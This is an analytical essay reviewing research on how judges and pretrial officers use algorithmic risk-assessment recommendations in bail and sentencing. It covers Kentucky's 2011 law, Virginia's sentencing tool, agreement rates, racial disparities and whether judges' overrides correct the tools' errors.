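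Judges can often agree with the tool without relying on it. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations to release, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39% and 43%. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, and in misdemeanour cases they ignored half of the recommendations not to release on recognizance. They seem to have released more people generally, except in violent felony cases, and this happened to match a tool that nearly always recommends release.

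The same difficulty affects a study of individual judges by the research institute RAND. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. As in New York, judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped to predict how often the judge followed the tool, but the researchers' information about the judges left half of the variation between them unexplained. A defendant's chance of getting a recommended release may therefore depend a good deal on the judge.

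Observational comparisons in RAND's records also show that judges with high agreement rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates. Recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. The same comparisons show smaller racial disparities in detention where judges followed the recommendations more often.

Anwar and colleagues then project that if the judges with low agreement rates followed the tool more often, more people could go home before trial and racial disparities would shrink, without any effect on public safety. This goes beyond the comparison because it assumes that the stricter judges would get the same results as their colleagues if they changed their habits. That assumption is more credible if both groups handle similar defendants and have similar supervision available. Even then, the finding may reflect differences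 in leniency more than the effect of the tool. It is decent evidence that the stricter judges could release more people safely, but weaker evidence that showing them a score would make them do it.

In some courts, judges are more lenient than the advice they receive. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a large county in the southeastern United States. Pretrial staff recommended detention for 78% of defendants, but judges detained only 39%. Judges followed 53% of the recommendations overall, including 81% of those to release and 45% of those to detain. About nine in ten departures were towards release.

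The county used the PSA, but its matrix contained no recommendation to detain. The pretrial staff added that option themselves, and recommended detention even for 45% of the people with the lowest score for violent arrest. The study's agreement rate therefore measures how often judges agreed with the staff rather than with the PSA. Together, the figures from the county and New York suggest that judges have their own idea of how many people to release, and that the agreement rate depends largely on how far the local advice differs from that idea.

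### Courts with and without a tool

Studies that compare decisions made with and without a tool come closer to measuring its influence. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 22 such studies, covering about 1.4 million adults and adolescents. Fifteen found that detention or imprisonment fell at some stage after courts or agencies adopted a tool.

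Thirteen of the studies reported enough detail for the reviewers to combine their results. The pooled odds ratio for detention or imprisonment was 0.63. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 40% of people were in custody without a tool, this ratio would reduce that to about 30%. For pretrial detention alone, the ratio was 0.52, which would reduce the same 40% to about 26%. The change in reoffending was much smaller. Its pooled odds ratio was 0.85, so if 30% of people reoffended without a tool, about 27% would with one.

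Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence for both the fall in custody and the fall in reoffending as low. Only one of the 22 studies assigned people at random, and the reviewers judged that 13 had a serious risk of bias. Many compared defendants from before and after a tool was introduced without checking that the two groups were alike. Imprisonment was already falling across the United States, which could make any new tool look effective, and some places introduced alternatives to detention at the same time as the tool. When the reviewers removed the studies with a serious risk of bias, neither fall was statistically significant.

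The average also combines opposite results. In one study of juvenile courts, custody rates fell from 46–47% to 31–33% in places that had used custody heavily, but rose from 8% to 21% in a place that had rarely used it. The tool may have moved courts with unusual rates closer to common practice. But extreme rates also tend to move back towards the average by chance, so some of these changes might have happened without the tool.

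In a later Indiana study with a more careful comparison, *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, Lowder and colleagues (2021) matched 2,631 defendants who received a risk assessment during a one-year pilot with two groups who had none. According to Bechtel and colleagues' summary, defendants with assessments were more likely than unassessed defendants from the same year to be released without having to pay. When decisions followed the local guidelines, more defendants were released and they spent less time in jail. This last result should be read with some caution, because judges may follow guidelines most readily when release is already the easy choice.

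There is less evidence about race. Only six of the studies in Viljoen's review examined it, and two found that disparities shrank. In one of those two, from Multnomah County, detention admissions fell by 57% for Black youths and 41% for white youths after the county introduced a tool designed to avoid racial bias.

*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) later reviewed 21 articles on whether risk assessment tools affect disparities. Ten reported that tools neither created nor worsened disparities, eight that tools reduced them, and three that tools had a harmful unequal effect. Only one of those three received a strong quality rating. The review did not calculate a pooled effect, and it described the quality of the research as low. Because a tally of articles counts a small, weak study as much as a large, careful one, these numbers don't measure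 how much disparities changed.

Lawson and colleagues insist on a comparison with decisions made without a tool, because courts treated racial groups differently long before they had risk scores. New York's figures from 2021 to 2023 show unequal decisions alongside nearly equal recommendations, but they include no such comparison, so they can't show whether the tool reduced the inequality, increased it or had no effect.

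### Time, blame and a useful excuse

The tools appear more influential when researchers ask judges directly. Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey in 30 jurisdictions that used the PSA, in which 80% of judges said it always or often informed their release decisions. A third of judges considered the loss of their own discretion a weakness of the tool. However, a judge can say that a score informed a decision after thinking about it for a moment and setting bail anyway.

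For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Esthappan interviewed 27 judges from four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts between July 2022 and July 2023. The interviewees made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts. Their most common estimate of a hearing's length was five minutes. Some judges received the file as the clerk called the case.

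Judges who were short of time could use a score instead of reading the file. One judge said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score and decided whether he agreed with it, but he found scores most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to go through the file. Another judge distrusted the interview answers behind the scores but still used the scores as a baseline, mainly when they were very high or very low. Judges thus had the most reason to rely on a score when they had the least time to find a mistake in it, which is when automation bias would do the most harm. The interviews don't establish how often the scores were wrong in those hurried cases.

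Other judges departed from scores because they thought the tool had missed something or weighed it badly. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old found with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score came from a long criminal record. She also worried that scores overlooked weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a low-scoring defendant accused of using an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition than usual. The judge said the nature of the charge outweighed the score. Many judges treated serious charges as exceptions, which helps explain the 11% agreement rate in New York's weapons cases.

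Fear of blame made judges more cautious. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the judge's name may be in the newspaper the next day. Judges in one court called this the newspaper rule. A judge who detains someone needlessly doesn't get that kind of publicity.

Some evidence from decisions, as well as interviews, suggests that public and political pressure affects how judges use risk scores. Esthappan cites research in which judges departed from the scores in the harsher direction more often after a widely noticed event, such as when a defendant whom a local court had released in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime. Viljoen and colleagues report that a tool in Philadelphia at first led to more releases of low-risk defendants. As the political climate changed, judges overrode it much more often and detention rose.

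The score can also protect a judge from criticism. One judge admitted to using it to justify his decision when a victim wanted someone locked up and he didn't. He could point to the score and the statute and explain that his job was to set a bond based on them. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges who found a score inconvenient would say "despite" the score and then give their own view of the case.

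Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to make punitive decisions look legitimate. Some of the article's most vivid examples count against this, such as the judge who resisted a victim's wishes and the one who dismissed a high score in the crack case. I find the broader finding that judges cited scores when it helped them and otherwise set them aside more convincing. A score cited in a transcript may therefore be a reason the judge found after making the decision.

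Interviews have a similar weakness. Judges may misremember what persuaded them, or prefer to give a respectable reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from 1975 in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that still happens, a judge who follows a prosecutor's request for bail might later tell an interviewer that the charge was serious, and the interviewer would record this as doubt about the tool. Researchers would need to know what the prosecutor asked for in each case to distinguish deference to the prosecutor from doubt about the tool.

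### A tool that judges didn't notice

Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to ordinary sentences. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Many of the judges had no opinion of the tool because they barely knew it existed. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

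The tool's output was unusually vague. It calculated a score from 0 to 18, but judges saw only the words "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. "Additional Information" meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report. An earlier version would have shown the score and how the defendant compared with other people, but the commission removed both after years of objections, including warnings that the tool would worsen racial bias. The compromise reduced the danger that a judge would defer to a misleading number, but it also gave judges little reason to look at the output.

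Most of the judges already had firm habits about background reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained facts a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

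Other judges had never found the recommendation on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

About half of the judges also worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias. Pruss treats these doubts as secondary, since many of the same judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even judges enthusiastic about other risk tools ignored this one. The sample was small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. But those who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, so the study is unlikely to have exaggerated how widely judges ignored this one. The commission's own figures support that finding, since judges did not change how often they ordered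 reports after the tool arrived.

A court record could easily misrepresent judges who always or never order a report, without exercising any judgement about the tool. Those who always order one will match every "Additional Information" message, while those who never do will appear to reject them all.

### Recommendations that change before the hearing

Some pretrial officers, like judges, can override a risk tool. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, mostly officers and supervisors, and visited eight jurisdictions. The officers interview defendants, enter the facts used to calculate the score and prepare the report for the judge. In Virginia, where most of the interviews took place, they may also replace the tool's recommendation with their own if they explain why in writing.

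Officers' decisions about what to enter into a risk tool can change its recommendation before anyone overrides it. Virginia's tool counts whether a defendant has a job. One officer required at least 20 hours of work a week and a colleague in the same office required 30, so a defendant working 25 hours could get a different score depending on who conducted the interview. They also disagreed about how to treat odd jobs. Another officer described changing the answers about employment and drug use when a defendant was close to a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the more favourable version.

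The officers' reasons resemble the judges'. Some thought a homeless heroin user would be safer in jail, although the tool was designed to predict missed court dates and arrests rather than self-harm. Others feared public anger over charges such as rape or child sexual abuse. One officer recommended against release in rape cases so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency if the defendant attacked someone else. If the defendant ought to go free, the officer reasoned, "let the judge override me".

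That officer was counting on the judge to correct an overcautious recommendation, but a judge with five minutes for the case may be counting on the officer to have assessed it properly. The defendant may then stay in jail without either of them having decided that detention was necessary.

These changes can also distort agreement rates. Suppose a tool recommends release in 100 cases and officers change 15 of those recommendations to detention. The judge detains all 15 and releases 70 of the other 85. The judge has agreed with the officers in 85 cases but with the tool in only 70. A researcher who has only the final reports would calculate the higher figure and mistake it for the rate of agreement with the tool.

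Virginia tells officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that some officers got around the limit by keeping the formal recommendation and adding written comments for the court about aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Formal overrides are recorded, so supervisors can count them, and written comments at least reach the judge. But when an officer changes an answer about drug use before calculating the score, the judge sees an ordinary recommendation and has no reason to ask about it.

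## What changed when Kentucky and Virginia gave judges recommendations

A new law can show how much a recommendation influences judges if it changes what they hear while the defendants stay much the same.

Suppose a state introduces release recommendations on 1 June. People arrested in May and July probably have similar records, so a jump in releases between the two months suggests the recommendations mattered. But the police may also have started making fewer arrests in June. Researchers can allow for this if the recommendations covered only some defendants. If releases rise by 15 percentage points in the covered group and by 2 points in the other, the estimated effect is 13 points, assuming anything else that changed in June affected both groups equally. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

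Researchers can also compare defendants on either side of a cut-off. If judges get a release recommendation for defendants with up to 13 points but none for those with 14 or more, they receive different advice about people with 13 and 14 points, whose records are almost the same. A sudden drop in releases at 14 points would suggest that the advice matters. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures the effect only for people near the cut-off. Neither method relies on judges to remember accurately what persuaded them.

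### Kentucky's law of June 2011

Kentucky's courts have used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In the version that took effect in March 2011, a court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant, worth up to 24 points. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed hearing (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) had 13 points and counted as moderate risk. If the same defendant also had no verified means of support, the score rose to 14, which counted as high risk.

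The officer then phoned a judge, usually within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, and described the person and the alleged offence. Officers could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but they did not give the number of points. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes.

Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown considerably since 2000, and the legislature wanted judges to require money bail less often. House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score and made no recommendation for people with a high one. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, a step that had been optional.

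The policy recommended release without money bail far more often than judges had been granting it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, while judges had been granting such release in only 32%. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, but a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

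The choice between money bail and release can matter a great deal to the defendant. McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge had set.

The law professor Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law's effects, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported her finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, with a larger effect for those the tool rated low or moderate risk. More than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

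If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen from about a third to at least 90%. The 13-point rise was less than a quarter of what the legislature had asked for, even before the effect faded. It also doesn't measure how many extra people went home, because some of those released without payment would otherwise have raised the money.

The effect may have faded for more than one reason. Old habits are a plausible explanation, and a researcher at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy told The Intercept that judges were overriding the tool's findings. But Kentucky also switched to the PSA in 2013, so the decline spans two different tools, and a longer before-and-after comparison includes more changes of this kind.

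### Different counties, different defendants

Bail practice in Kentucky also depends on the county. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* argues that where people live determines whether they stay in jail, and reports that nearly 60% of cases statewide have money bail.

Differences between counties can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants with a release recommendation. In the first, 900 are white and 100 are Black, and the judges respond to the new law by raising releases without payment from 30% to 50% for both groups. In the second, half are white and half are Black, and the judges keep releasing 30%. Across the two counties, 43% of white defendants now go free without payment but only 33% of Black defendants do, although both rates were 30% before. Researchers therefore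 have to compare defendants in the same county to find out whether judges apply the advice unequally.

Some evidence suggests that Kentucky judges read the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore a release recommendation for Black defendants with a moderate score than for white defendants with the same score. They seemed to treat "moderate" as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. The article attributes the study to Stevenson, but it is probably an earlier paper by Albright.

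The moderate category was wide, running from 6 to 13 points. If Black defendants in it had more points on average, judges who heard the details over the phone might have treated them more strictly for that reason. Comparing defendants with the same number of points would remove this explanation, but they could still differ in facts that the tool didn't count.

### The effect of the recommendation alone

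Stevenson's estimate combines the effects of everything the law changed. Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky was unusually suitable for this because officers calculated the scores the same way before and after June 2011. Judges could already hear in May that a defendant was a moderate risk, and in July they also heard advice not to require money bail.

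Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the new law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Among people with low or moderate scores, the rate of release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise among people with high scores, who got no recommendation. The two groups' rates had moved in parallel before the law, though Albright had less than three months of data to check this.

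The effect appeared at every score that carried a recommendation. For defendants who scored 0, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 60%. For those who scored 13, it rose by about 10 percentage points from 18%, a larger relative increase.

Albright then compared defendants just below each of two cut-offs with those just above it. The figures show how much more often the group below was released without money bail.

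| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points, where both the label and the recommendation differ | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points, where only the label differs | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The gap between 13 and 14 points existed before judges received recommendations. Part of it came from the word "high", and part came from earlier felony convictions, which were more common among people just above the line. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Among people with 14 points, judges released 16% without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

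Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law, so part of the 6.2 percentage points could be the effect of hearing "moderate" for the first time. The other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, helps to estimate how large that part is, because everyone there got the same recommendation and only the label could matter. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards. Since the first figure is 80% of the second, Albright infers that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, or 30–40%. McKay's article gives 50% for defendants near the cut-off, but that figure comes from a 2024 version of the research.

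The 80% figure is the least reliable one here because it depends on less than three months of decisions from before the law and assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both lines. If they had used them in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect near the cut-off.

Albright has another test that doesn't need this number, using defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had 0 points. Their rate of release without money bail also rose, by 14 to 15 percentage points from 66%. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low risk, so I find this more persuasive than the calculation at the cut-off.

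Albright cites two other studies that fit this result. In one, releases fell by half when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its own tool, although the agency changed the predictions at the same time. In the other, miscalculated sentence recommendations affected the sentences that judges imposed, whether the recommendations were too high or too low.

### Cover for a release that goes wrong

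Albright argues that judges responded to the recommendation, even if it added no information, because it reduced the personal consequences of a mistake. A judge who releases someone on the legislature's advice can share the blame with the legislature if the person commits a crime.

In the model behind this argument, *p* is the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and *M* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Money bail leads to detention with probability *q*, and *D* is the downside of that detention for the judge. The judge requires money bail when *pM* is greater than *qD*.

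In an invented example, *p* is 0.2 and *M* is 10, so release has an expected loss of 2. If *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 3, money bail has an expected loss of 1.5, and the judge chooses money bail. If the recommendation then reduces *M* from 10 to 7, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4, and the judge chooses release, although the defendant is as risky as before.

As the model predicts, releases rose for people with low and moderate scores and did not change for people with high scores. If recommendations influenced judges only by informing them about risk, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions.

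A recommendation to detain someone leaves the judge's legal power to release them intact, but it can also make using that power riskier for the judge. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail did not match the person's risk assessment. Calling a tool assistive is therefore less reassuring when its recommendations are harsh.

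Evidence from Virginia is consistent with this. A working version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined a separate sentencing tool for sex offenders. The tool could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range for people with high scores. Sentences were 34% longer for people just over the cut-off than for those just under it. Yet incarceration and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall after the tool was introduced. Judges may have felt able to be lenient because a low score gave them political protection.

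Neither study measured blame directly. Kentucky's judges may have followed the recommendations out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than explaining themselves to an officer on the phone. The blame theory also doesn't easily explain why the effect faded, because a recommendation should protect a judge from blame about as well after five years as after five weeks. Perhaps judges learned that newspapers blamed them even when they followed the recommendation.

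### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

Virginia's legislature voted in 1994 to abolish parole, which would keep violent offenders in prison for longer. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, the state adopted risk assessment in sentencing to offset the cost by sending fewer nonviolent offenders to prison. The goal was to divert 25% of eligible offenders to alternative punishments, according to a National Institute of Justice evaluation (2002).

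Courts across Virginia began using a risk assessment tool in the early 2000s for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies. It produces a score from facts such as the offender's age group and criminal record. Offenders who score below a cut-off receive a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation, but the judge can reject it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but that the tool did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety. In the working version, offenders just inside the low-risk group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

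To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with people convicted of other felonies, before and after it was introduced. Relative to the comparison group, incarceration of eligible offenders rose by 1 percentage point, sentences by about 4%, and new felony convictions within three years by 0.8 percentage points. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) gives the detailed estimates.

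The reoffending estimates depend a little on the measure. Counting the three years from release instead of from sentencing gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but counting new charges instead of new convictions shows no clear change. None of the estimates suggests that the tool made the public safer.

In theory, a judge who knows who is most likely to reoffend can prevent more crime with the same number of prison places. The tool's poor predictions partly explain the lack of improvement. The tool scored 58% on the measure that put the PSA at about 63% in Multnomah County. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with much more information about each person, and it scored only 59%. Their comparison around the cut-off showed that prison made people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing, so prison doesn't appear to have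 cancelled out the benefits by increasing reoffending.

The other reason is that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, a judge who won't jail people for being young gives up much of the tool's potential benefit.

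The tool's influence also declined over time, as it had in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges didn't find the scores useful. Local conditions may have mattered too. In *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice quotes the commission's observation that judges see the tool as useful only where acceptable alternatives exist. The commission also wanted to remind judges that an alternative sentence counts as following the guidelines when the tool recommends it, which suggests that some judges didn't know this.

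Two states are a small sample, but the declines in both suggest that officials should be wary of an evaluation that stops after the first year, because they might credit a tool with an effect that is already wearing off.

### Larger reductions in another Virginia study

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* gives a more favourable account of similar cases. Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of management science, led a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation were almost a month shorter on average.

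Tulane's figures describe low-risk offenders, while Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction covers everyone eligible for the tool. Both can be true, as these invented numbers show.

| | Incarcerated before the tool | Incarcerated after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 500 low-risk offenders | 400 | 370 |
| 500 higher-risk offenders | 400 | 430 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

A study of the low-risk group would find that the tool kept 30 people out of custody, but a study of all 1,000 would find no change, because judges had also put 30 more higher-risk people in custody. Stevenson and Doleac think something like this happened in Virginia. Their own comparison at the cut-off agrees with the other research that a recommendation helped the people who received it.

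They differ more seriously on reoffending. Tulane reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with nearly 26% when the judge incarcerated them instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the two percentages. As with bail, judges may have jailed people for something the score leaves out, so the jailed group could have reoffended more even if jail did no harm. Stevenson and Doleac's cut-off comparison is less prone to this problem, because offenders one point below and one point above the line should be similar even in ways nobody recorded. They found that incarceration lowered reoffending.

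The 26% might even mean that judges were good at spotting mistakes in the tool's low-risk group. But it might also reflect some harm from jail, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

### Unequal use of the same recommendation

The Tulane study found that when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges disproportionately denied it to Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. However, the recommendations led to more equal treatment of men and women.

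As in New York, if judges agree with the recommendations more often for one group than another, that alone does not prove selective adherence, because they may already have been harsher with one group. More invented figures illustrate the difference.

| Share given an alternative sentence | White offenders | Black offenders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a recommendation, in either court | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
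| With a recommendation, first court | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| With a recommendation, second court | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Judges in both courts agree with the tool more often when the offender is white. In the first court, the recommendation helps both groups by 15 percentage points, so the existing gap remains. In the second, it helps white offenders by 15 points and Black offenders by only 5, so selective adherence widens the gap.

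Tulane's account suggests that Virginia resembles the second court. According to the university, judges sentenced Black and white defendants about equally harshly based on risk scores alone, and a gap between the two groups appeared when the tool recommended an alternative.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. One estimate, using six years of data, suggests that sentences for Black defendants rose by about 6% relative to those for white defendants, with a margin of error from a 2% fall to a 15% rise.

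In the courts where the low-risk label had the largest effect on sentences, racial disparities did increase after the tool arrived. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so fewer of them qualified for leniency, and judges also treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. High-scoring white defendants were more likely than high-scoring Black defendants to receive a lenient sentence anyway.

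Disparities grew in the courts of the judges who responded most to the low-risk label. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce bias by persuading judges to take a tool more seriously.

### Could missing facts explain the gap?

Judges know things about offenders that researchers don't, which may partly explain why they depart from the tool. *Risk and Resources* drew on 24 interviews about low-level sentencing in Virginia and found that use of the tool's results depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes. If Black offenders more often live in places without a drug treatment programme, statewide figures will show unequal treatment even if every judge is even-handed.

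Stevenson and Doleac's appendix allows a partial test. It compares the sentences of people with the same risk score, then adds information in stages. I have converted the results into approximate percentages.

| What the comparison holds constant | Black offenders' sentences | Sentences of offenders under 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Also the sentence recommended by the guidelines | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
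| Also the judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| Also a second risk estimate | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

All four comparisons also control for sex, marital status and employment. Adding the guideline sentence, which reflects the offence and the criminal record, removes almost half of the racial gap. Facts missing from the risk score therefore explain much of the gap, and comparing people only by their scores would exaggerate the inequality.

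Comparing offenders before the same judge removes most differences between places, including whether a programme exists nearby, but the racial gap shrinks only from 15% to 12%. Local resources may affect how often judges use alternatives without explaining much of that gap.

The last row tests whether judges were responding to real differences in risk that the official score left out. It uses Stevenson and Doleac's second risk estimate, which includes exact age, a fuller criminal history and race. If judges were responding to Black offenders being riskier than their official scores suggested, holding this estimate constant should have reduced the gap, but it made no real difference.

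The test isn't conclusive. The second estimate was only slightly better than chance, and the data do not seem to include the strength of the evidence, the terms of a plea deal or whether a place in a treatment programme was available to the offender. The figures also cover everyone with a score, including people the tool did not recommend for an alternative. They are fairly good evidence that judges sentenced similar people differently by race, but weaker evidence that the recommendation itself had an unequal effect. Laboratory experiments can hold every fact of a case constant except race, so they are better suited to that question.

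The gap by age is easier to interpret, because it hardly changes from row to row and judges openly regard young people as less to blame. Statistically, this is also selective adherence, since judges follow a high score less readily when the offender is 20. Whether that is a fault depends on what sentencing is for.

### What strict obedience would have changed

Recommendations changed decisions in both states, but judges still rejected many of them. Kentucky's judges still required money bail from most of the people the legislature wanted released without it, and Virginia's judges refused most of the recommended alternatives. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, found that use of Virginia's tool varied widely and that judges were divided about risk assessment. People who described these tools as assistive were right that judges used their own judgement.

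Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations. In one version, every low-risk offender avoids custody, and the share of eligible offenders who go to jail or prison falls by 19 percentage points. In a more cautious version, low-risk offenders who would have gone to prison spend a year in jail instead, and the share falls by 7 percentage points. Either result would have been closer to the legislature's original aim than what happened.

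But young offenders would have fared worse if judges had followed every recommendation. In practice, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew by 12% relative to older offenders' sentences. If judges had always followed the tool, those increases would have been 15 points and 53%. The simulations for race were less consistent. Some showed that always following the tool would have lengthened Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants', while others showed little change.

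So Virginia's judges protected many young people from the tool's harshest effects, but also jailed many people it had rated as safe to leave in the community. An average effect close to zero doesn't show either pattern. To keep the first kind of override and discourage the second, a state would need to know which overrides were corrections and which were errors.

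## Whether judges' overrides correct the tool's errors

To tell which overrides were corrections and which were errors, a state would have to know how defendants would have behaved if judges had decided differently. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. The details come from the 2023 working version, which has the same main results and covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases.

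### A decision made from one report

The city's tool produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. It recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Unlike the PSA in Multnomah County, this tool advises judges on whether to jail someone.

The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the tool doesn't count, such as the defendant's address and the details of the charge. The officer who prepares the report can also list aggravating factors and suggest an override. In one case, the tool recommended release with in-person check-ins for a homeless defendant accused of endangering the welfare of children. The officer wanted something harsher because the defendant seemed dangerous to others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on pretrial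 release for similar charges.

Judges usually decide based on this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video and the prosecutor almost never attends. Researchers who read the reports can therefore see most of what the judge saw.

| | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended detention |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 31,992 | 5,863 |
| Defendants released before trial | 88% | 54% |
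| Overrides | 12% | 54% |
| Released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest | 14% | 29% |

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. They did respond to the tool, since the release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches to detention.

These figures count what happened to the defendant, which may differ from what the judge wanted. Of the people who went free against the tool's advice, 82% had money bail. A judge may have set bail expecting that the defendant couldn't pay, but if the defendant paid, the study would still count the release as a lenient override.

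### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

A judge may override a tool because she accepts more risk than its designers did, or because she disagrees with its assessment of who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test her predictions. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool when it released the same share of defendants as she did, building on earlier bail research.

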